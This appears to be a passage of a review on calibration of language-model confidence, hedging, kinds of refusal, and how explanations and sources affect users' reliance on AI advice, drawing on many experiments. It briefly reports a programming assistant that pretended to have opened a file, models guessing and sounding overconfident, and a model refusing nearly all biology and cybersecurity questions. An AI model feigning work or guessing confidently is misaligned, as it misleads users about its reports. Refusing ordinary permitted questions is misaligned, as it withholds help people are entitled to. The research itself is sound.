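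### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which shows how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, write it as:

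ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, N is the total number of answers, and conf and acc are the bin's average confidence and accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 percentage points, and if it gives no other answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 20 points. If it also gives 300 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 180 right, those answers have no gap, so the ECE drops to 5 points (100/400 × 20), although the model is as overconfident as before on the answers it presents as most certain. A gap of a given size also adds the same amount to the ECE whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

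Even perfect calibration may not help a user decide which answers to follow. The tax chatbot in the earlier example is right 84 per cent of the time. If it attached "84 per cent confident" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its user would learn no more than from its overall accuracy. She needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

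### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the highest probability among the letters A to D as the model's confidence. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Token probabilities are harder to interpret in running text, where a model may give "Paris" a low probability just because "the French capital" would fit equally well.

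Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten name the same drug, the researchers score the model's confidence in that answer as 80 per cent. This method detects made-up answers that change each time, but not a mistake that the model repeats.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. According to Steyvers and colleagues, earlier work found this less accurate than reading token probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

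Most users see only words, which can introduce further misunderstandings. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each of GPT-4o's phrases on a set of science questions. "I'm sure" and "pretty sure" both averaged 1.00. "I think" averaged 0.71 and "I'm confident" 0.65, though a reader would naturally take "I'm confident" as the stronger of the two. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people also interpret such words differently from one another. It found that language models rank the words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. A model that chose its words on this scale would sound less sure to readers than its probabilities warranted.

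### Why models guess

A test that only counts right answers gives a model nothing for "I don't know", whereas a blind guess at a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will therefore favour the version that guesses. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k* points, an answer that has probability *p* of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering then pays only if:

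p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50 per cent when k = 1 and 75 per cent when k = 3. The participants whom Marcoccia and colleagues paid had a threshold of 50 per cent.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of this kind. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. On the original version, Artificial Analysis found that only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. It got 79 per cent of the questions right, so it must have got about 12 per cent wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the remaining 9 per cent. Despite this large improvement, it still gave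 a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

Training might also make answers sound more certain than they should. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this produces overly convincing text. They also suggest, though they tested neither idea, that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

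### Predicting success at a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher estimates for tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at estimating their chances, although the more capable of Anthropic's Claude models were less overconfident.

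The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid jobs. A success earned a dollar, a failure lost a dollar, and the model could decline. Each model could do about half the jobs, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth job and made a profit, although it had become no better at predicting which jobs it could do. Its estimates were already somewhat informative, but it gained nothing from them while it accepted too many jobs. Similarly, a chatbot that could tell its better answers from its worse ones gains nothing from this ability if it words them all alike.

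In a third experiment, the models worked on 499 longer software tasks and updated their estimates after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did no better than the others. An agent's rising confidence during a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is going well.

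The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. The researchers also had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments. More recently, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models are overconfident on all kinds of task and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks, where users most need a warning.

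Models seem to be better at indicating which of their individual answers are likely to be right than at judging their overall skill at a task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models that estimated probabilities, such as the risk of an outcome for a particular person. A model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it did. But the models were more accurate on cases where their estimates were more extreme, so the estimates could help decide when to abstain, even though they were badly calibrated. Users may therefore learn little by asking a chatbot whether it is good at tax questions.

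### What readers infer from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model conveys its confidence to readers. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, participants saw the models' default explanations.

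| Model and type of question | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of readers' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence, measured by token probabilities, was higher for the right answer about three times in four. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only about six times in ten, so the default explanations failed to convey most of the information in the token probabilities about which answers to doubt. Readers also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

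In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest, with a median of nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, but also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of an opening "I'm not sure".

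The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they analysed only the cases where they happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these cases, readers' judgments were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Few participants knew the subjects well, and knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who has no better answer and no way to find one. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time.

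### Hedging in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers attributed to a fictitious search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were right. A control group saw the answers without hedges. For the remaining two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

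People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than the control group (74.8 against 80.9 per cent) and answered correctly more often (72.8 against 63.9 per cent). Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically non-significant effects in the same direction. The group without AI was correct most often (74.2 per cent). Nearly everyone in that group searched the web, compared with about a fifth of the control group.

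The table shows how often people gave the right answer, depending on whether the system was right.

| What people saw | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges (control) | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
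| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges led people to reject both wrong and right answers, but more of the wrong ones. This breakdown was exploratory, and it is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was not evidence that an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, 34 per cent reported searching the web themselves when an answer was hedged, compared with 23 per cent when it was not.

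The table also shows little sign that selective warnings make answers without one look vetted, which is a worry about this kind of hedging. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the two hedging groups did at least about as well as the control group, though Kim and colleagues did not test that comparison directly.

The wording affected how people explained the hedges. In the first-person group, 20.7 per cent attributed them to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent in the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Users may therefore learn more about the system's scope from "I'm not sure" than from "it's not clear". But first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 in the control group).

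### How the same hedge changes meaning

A phrase such as "I think it's" has no fixed effect on readers. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 450 participants, on how the setting changes people's reliance on the same words. The 2024 version describes three of these experiments, each with 50 people. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They then chose to rely on the hidden answer or to look it up later. They gained a point if they relied on a right answer and lost one if they relied on a wrong answer, and their score did not change if they looked it up. The points did not affect their pay.

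In one experiment, each person played with two agents. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 questions. For ten others, one agent used strong phrases such as "I'm certain it's", and the other used weak ones such as "it could be". People relied on strong phrases 95 per cent of the time and on weak ones 10 per cent. They relied on moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the agent used weak phrases elsewhere. People evidently judge a hedge against the agent's usual tone, so making a chatbot more confident overall also changes how people interpret its existing hedges.

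Participants rated the unsure agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 versus 3.35 out of 5), and only 40 per cent were willing to work with it again, compared with 74 per cent for the confident agent. They never learned which agent was more accurate, so they were judging tone alone. A developer whose model expresses uncertainty honestly could lose users to a competitor whose model is no better but sounds more confident.

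Subject matter also affected reliance. People relied on weak phrases about 15 per cent of the time for college mathematics and 7 per cent for law, perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation.

The best-known result from *Rel-A.I.*, as stated in its 2025 abstract, is that greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made agents seem more competent and led people to rely on them 30 per cent more. In the 2024 version, adding a greeting raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The 30 per cent was the difference in reliance between participants who thought the greeting agent more competent and those who thought it less so. That is a correlation, and people who already liked an agent may have both rated it higher and relied on it more. The 1.7-point increase is the better estimate of a greeting's own effect.

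### Does hedging only lower reliance?

An obvious objection to hedging is that it works like a disclaimer, making people follow less advice without making them better judges of it. Whether it does can be stated as a condition. Suppose a reader sets aside every hedged answer and works out her own. Let R and W be the shares of the system's answers that are right and wrong. Let *a* be how often she would succeed alone on the questions the system gets right, and *b* how often she would succeed on those it gets wrong. Each hedge on a right answer then costs her 1 − *a* right answers on average, and each hedge on a wrong one gains her *b*. Hedging makes her more accurate if:

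(hedge rate on wrong answers) / (hedge rate on right answers) > R(1 − a) / (W × b)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, *a* was 0.779 and *b* was 0.647 for the group without AI. Half the system's answers were wrong, so R and W are equal and the threshold is 0.34. Hedges placed at random have a ratio of 1, well above that threshold. If the system had been right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold would have been 3.1, and random hedges would have made people less accurate. The benefit that Kim and colleagues found therefore depends on how often the system was wrong. For a good chatbot, hedges must be several times more frequent on wrong answers than on right ones to improve accuracy.

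Models could meet this condition if they hedged sparingly. If a model's confidence on right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.75 could hedge on 37 per cent of its wrong answers and only 10 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 3.7. If it hedged on 30 per cent of its right answers, it would hedge on 67 per cent of its wrong ones, and the ratio would fall to 2.2. A reader judging by default explanations, with an AUC of 0.59, would doubt 17 per cent of wrong answers for every 10 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. Readers therefore need the model's hedges to reach the threshold, and the hedges help only if readers notice the difference.

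Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a task similar to Kim's, but with a model's real uncertainty estimates instead of random hedges. They gave 192 people with university degrees eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

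| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong. Shaded words increased agreement overall, whereas similar highlighting had made people reject more bad advice in the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson. Scores for each step made people check less. Participants who saw these scores clicked on a source for 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. People may take a detailed breakdown as a sign that the answer has already been checked.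 Yet these participants were less confident in their own answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show people what current methods produce, so they did not select answers by how good the estimates were. They note that such estimates are often overconfident on wrong answers. Their result is therefore evidence against these estimates more than against expressing uncertainty. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

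The objection holds for many hedges in use, but not for all possible ones. A hedge helps when it appears much more often on wrong answers than on right ones, readers notice it, and they have something better to turn to. The last condition matters most for readers who can look the answer up. If the source they consult is always right, *a* and *b* are both 1, the threshold drops to zero, and the only harm from a hedge on a right answer is lost time.

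### Three kinds of refusal

A system can also decline to answer. Refusals look alike but can have different causes, and a user should draw a different conclusion from each cause. The examples are again for the tax chatbot.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What the user learns | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do it | "I can't open the file you linked to" | All requests of this kind will fail until the product changes | Paste in the text, or use another tool |
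| Does not know | "I don't know this year's threshold" | This question is outside the scope, though similar ones may not be | Look it up |
| Not permitted | "I'm not allowed to advise on offshore trusts" | There is a rule, which is no evidence about ability | Ask an accountant |

A user who confuses them may rely on the chatbot too little or too much. If she mistakes a rule for an inability, she may conclude that the chatbot is bad at everything to do with trusts and stop asking questions it could answer, much as Siri's users gave up on whole classes of task after a few failures. If she mistakes an inability for a rule, she may reword her request to get round it, and the chatbot might then pretend to have opened the file, as the programming assistant studied by O'Brien and colleagues sometimes did. If she mistakes "I don't know" for a rule, she may press for an answer she thinks the chatbot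 is withholding, and get a guess.

Professional testers also have to decide how to interpret refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety rules complicated independent tests of that model. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included substitute answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the older model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. Neither scoring method measures what Fable 5 could do in biology. A biologist can use the scores that count refusals as failures to judge how useful the product would be to her, but she would be mistaken to infer that the model knew no biology.

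Users also make such guesses about hedges. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought that the developer wanted to avoid liability, or that the system was not supposed to give medical advice. Kim and colleagues observe that these explanations may not reduce over-reliance. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as legal caution has no reason to doubt the answer that follows.

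A refusal that states its cause would prevent much of this confusion. If a chatbot says "I can't see your tax return, so I can't work out what you owe", the user learns what is missing and how to supply it. A partial answer can be even more informative. If the chatbot explains how a threshold works but says it doesn't have this year's figure, the user knows which part to look up. None of the experiments described here tested whether people draw the right conclusions from different kinds of refusal, so the case for stating the cause is based on reasoning about what users need to know.

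### The cost of refusing too often

A hedged answer still gives users advice they can choose to follow, whereas a refusal leaves them with whatever they can find elsewhere, which may be worse if the system would have been right. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who could search the web but had no AI were right on 77.9 per cent of the questions that the system answered correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent in the control group, which had the system's answers. If the system had refused those questions, its users would have given about one fewer right answer for every ten of them.

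A test that only penalises wrong answers can hide this drawback. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. A model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate. In an earlier round of Artificial Analysis' tests, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A low rate is a sign that a model rarely guesses, but it doesn't show how many questions the model can answer correctly.

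The results from late 2026 include two quite different ways of doing well. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. Its net score was below the third-placed entry's 64, so it answered at most about 65 per cent of questions correctly. The table uses this maximum for Gemini in comparing it with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
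| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (best case) | 65 | 1 | 34 |

Fable gives 14 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, Fable is the better choice unless the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. The harm is probably below that threshold for a pub quiz question but almost certainly above it for a question about a drug dose. The right rate of refusal therefore depends on the question, and a chatbot that refuses equally often on all subjects will refuse too often on some and too rarely on others.

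## Explanations and sources attached to advice

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. If the tax chatbot tells a user that she owes nothing, it might add that she earned £9,000 and that tax starts at £12,000. These reasons can help her tell whether the advice is good, because she knows what she earned and can look up the threshold. The explanation also makes the chatbot seem competent, which can lead her to follow more of its advice, good or bad, even if she checks nothing. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, which covers 217 studies, Nunes and Jannach draw a similar distinction between explanations that help people make better decisions and explanations that persuade them to make a particular choice.

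### Explanations in expert systems

Early expert systems often explained a recommendation by listing the rules that led to it. According to Nunes and Jannach, people without specialist knowledge found these lists hard to understand, and in many cases the lists were useful only for debugging. Even if a list accurately records how the program reached its conclusion, users who can't judge the rules can't use it to check the advice.

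*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* treats explanations as a way to help users learn, and takes its distinction between feedforward and feedback from learning theory. A feedforward explanation comes before the recommendation and offers general knowledge that does not depend on what the system later recommends. A feedback explanation gives the reasons for a particular recommendation, so it can reveal a mistake about the case at hand.

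In the 1993 doctoral thesis *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgments with an expert system. People who used more feedback explanations judged more accurately but did not rate the system as more useful. People who used more feedforward explanations rated it as more useful but judged no better. Participants opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system almost completely or hardly at all. A user who already agrees with a wrong recommendation is therefore unlikely to open the explanation that might reveal the mistake.

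Arnold and colleagues gave a fully working expert system and a complex insolvency task to practising insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners and managers and 82 less senior. The junior group used more feedforward explanations and definitions, while the senior group used more feedback explanations. Participants followed the system's recommendation more when explanations were available. Among the senior professionals, those who used more feedback explanations also followed the recommendation more.

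Greater adherence reflects better judgment only if the recommendations were better than the professionals' own conclusions, or if the professionals selectively followed the sound ones. Measuring adherence alone cannot establish either condition. The professionals also chose which explanations to open, so those who opened more may already have differed from the others.

Dhaliwal's finding on accuracy is more encouraging, but a good system can raise its users' accuracy just by persuading them to follow its advice. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and its user 70 per cent, an empty explanation that persuaded her to follow every recommendation would raise her accuracy by ten percentage points. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise this objection to a group of later experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions. The system in those experiments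 was much better than the people, and no group with explanations outperformed the system alone.

Some evidence suggests that experts assess what they read. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts were more critical than novices and harder for an expert system to persuade. Experts can compare the stated reasons with what they know, while novices may first need the terms defined. An experiment that included some deliberately wrong recommendations would show whether explanations also help experts reject bad advice.

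### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model explains its answer by producing more text to support it, and that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people each answer three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many participants took ChatGPT's explanations as more or less accurate accounts of how it had worked. One who knew the technology well objected that it was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

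ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of these. Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up requests, such as for a step-by-step explanation. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 second attempts, but became more confident in 19. Some felt surer simply because ChatGPT had repeated itself or told them more.

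Sources were more useful. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of these cases they had checked a source. One participant accepted a calculation about doubling grains of rice on the squares of a Go board until they looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a prepared reply to each question from a fictitious model, also called Theta. Half the replies were right. Some included a one-paragraph explanation, and some included three links. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search further. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over right and wrong replies.

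| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own answer right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The difference between these increases was not significant, so there is no firm evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong.

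Adding sources to a bare answer reduced over-reliance, lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points. There was no sign that it reduced reliance on right answers, as agreement with them rose by 6.2 points. That rise was not significant by itself, but the effect of sources differed significantly depending on whether Theta was right (p = .002).

Compared with giving both sources and an explanation, giving sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 percentage points, but it also reduced agreement with right answers by 6.5 points. At these rates, people get more questions right with sources alone only if the model is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, people would get about 69 questions in 100 right with sources alone and 74 with both.

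Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the sources, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Those who opened a source still answered wrongly 63 per cent of the time, although the pages were real and mostly accurate, perhaps because they didn't find the relevant sentence. They spent about two minutes on a question, twice as long as the others.

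Links also make a system seem more competent. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. A broken or irrelevant link might have the same effect while giving the user nothing to check. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that popular AI search tools often make statements their sources don't support.

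Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3 per cent (p = .002). Agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation averaged 73.2 per cent, so a visible contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of explaining. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the study did not measure how contradictions affect agreement with right answers. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, where contradictions appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, they lowered agreement without making people better at telling right answers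 from wrong ones.

### Highlighted words and similar examples

Two experiments with older kinds of explanation used the two-stage design. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words led people to follow more of the helpful advice but barely changed the share of unhelpful advice they rejected, which went from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent (p = .54). The appropriate reliance ratio works out at 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it.

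This looks like better discrimination, and the changes in accuracy are consistent with that. People's final answers were 2.5 points more accurate than their first ones with highlighting and 1.6 points less accurate without it, a significant difference (p = .02). But final accuracy with highlighting was still only 56.3 per cent, not significantly better than their accuracy before they saw any advice. The system was right on half of the selected reviews.

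*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports less favourable results. In the study, 274 people identified the birds in 12 photographs, with advice that was right for seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The other three groups also saw an explanation. The second group saw the pixels that had most influenced the system, the third saw the two most similar photographs from the system's training data, and the fourth saw those two photographs with their influential pixels marked.

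| What people saw | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice rejected | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
| Influential pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

Seeing similar photographs mostly increased people's reliance on advice, both helpful and unhelpful. People who saw them, with or without marked pixels, followed helpful advice more often than those who saw only marked pixels, and rejected unhelpful advice less often than those who saw no explanation. No kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy more than the advice alone did.

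In a second task, participants had to predict the system's answers for new photographs using only its explanations. When the system was wrong, people who saw good examples scored 34 points higher on this task than people who saw marked pixels. But being better at predicting the system's answers did not help them notice when those answers were wrong. The method selects photographs that resemble the new one, so if the system mistakes one species for a similar one, its examples will also resemble the bird in the new photograph.

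### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This would reconcile many of these results. In their example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and check whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a highlighted word in a hotel review shows what influenced the system but doesn't let the user verify whether the review is fake.

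Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the advice and whether people using the system did better than either the people or the system alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not allow verification and the combination did not do better. In three more, the combination did better without verification, but it also did better when no explanations were given. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the combination did better. All 29 results fit the view that explanations produce this gain only when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after publication, so predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

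*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and appeared to make people more accurate.

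The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. When the same path was given as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was hard work to follow, people over-relied more than with the highlighted path and about as much as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, which made the error almost impossible to miss. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

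Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. The tax chatbot, which is wrong 16 per cent of the time, can show what this implies. Suppose that a user takes 20 minutes to answer a question herself and always gets it right, and that following a wrong answer costs her 60 minutes later. If a check takes *C* minutes and reveals a share *d* of the errors, which she then corrects by working out the answer herself, the average cost of checking is:

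C + 0.16 × d × 20 + 0.16 × (1 − d) × 60

| Policy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|
| Answer every question herself | 20.0 minutes |
| Follow the chatbot without checking | 9.6 minutes |
| Check for 2 minutes; three in four errors show | 6.8 minutes |
| Check for 6 minutes; three in four errors show | 10.8 minutes |
| Check for 2 minutes; one in four errors shows | 10.0 minutes |

Checking is worthwhile in the third row, but in the last two she would do better to follow the chatbot blindly. A six-minute check takes far less time than solving the problem, but it still isn't worth doing. It would be worth doing if a wrong answer set her back two hours instead of one, because following blindly would then take up 19.2 minutes on average, compared with 13.2 if she checked for six minutes. An explanation therefore has to be quick to check, relative to both the work of solving the problem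 and the harm of an error, and errors have to be visible in it.

Errors in the mazes were visible by design, because every wrong path crossed a wall. But a wrong explanation from a language model can be short, clear and consistent, so users can read it quickly without noticing the error. Theta's explanation about Brazil was an exception, since anyone who compared its two population figures could see the mistake. Sources can reveal errors that the explanation doesn't, but reading them takes time, and most of Theta's users didn't do it.

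Highlighted words helped people accept good advice about hotel reviews even though they could not verify it. For many decisions, no explanation could let people verify the advice. For example, nothing a system writes today can prove that a defendant will not reoffend next year.

Explanations are more promising for factual questions. Fok and Weld give the example of a passage quoted from a trusted source, which lets a reader confirm the answer quickly. By this reasoning, a chatbot asked about a tax threshold should quote the official sentence that states it and link to the source, instead of listing long pages that mention it somewhere.

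### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

If explanations both inform and persuade, a system could choose them to offset the user's existing bias. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the system's answer and stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

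Doctors' trust in the system strongly predicted whether they accepted diagnoses from it that they had initially disagreed with. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the right ones, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher.

The researchers then varied the explanations. If a person's trust had fallen below 5, the next answer came with a few sentences in support of it. If trust had risen above 8, the answer came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In a separate test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group, the results in cases where the person and the model first disagreed were:

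| | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the main experiments, participants who saw supporting explanations when their trust was low rejected right advice less often. This drop was larger than any rise in how often they accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they got better at telling right advice from wrong and did not just rely on the advice more. Showing these explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

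A ten-second pause before people could give their final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. This fits the idea that people weigh the time and effort of checking advice, because someone who has to wait anyway loses no time by thinking it over. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second pause, which may account for some of their effect. However, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

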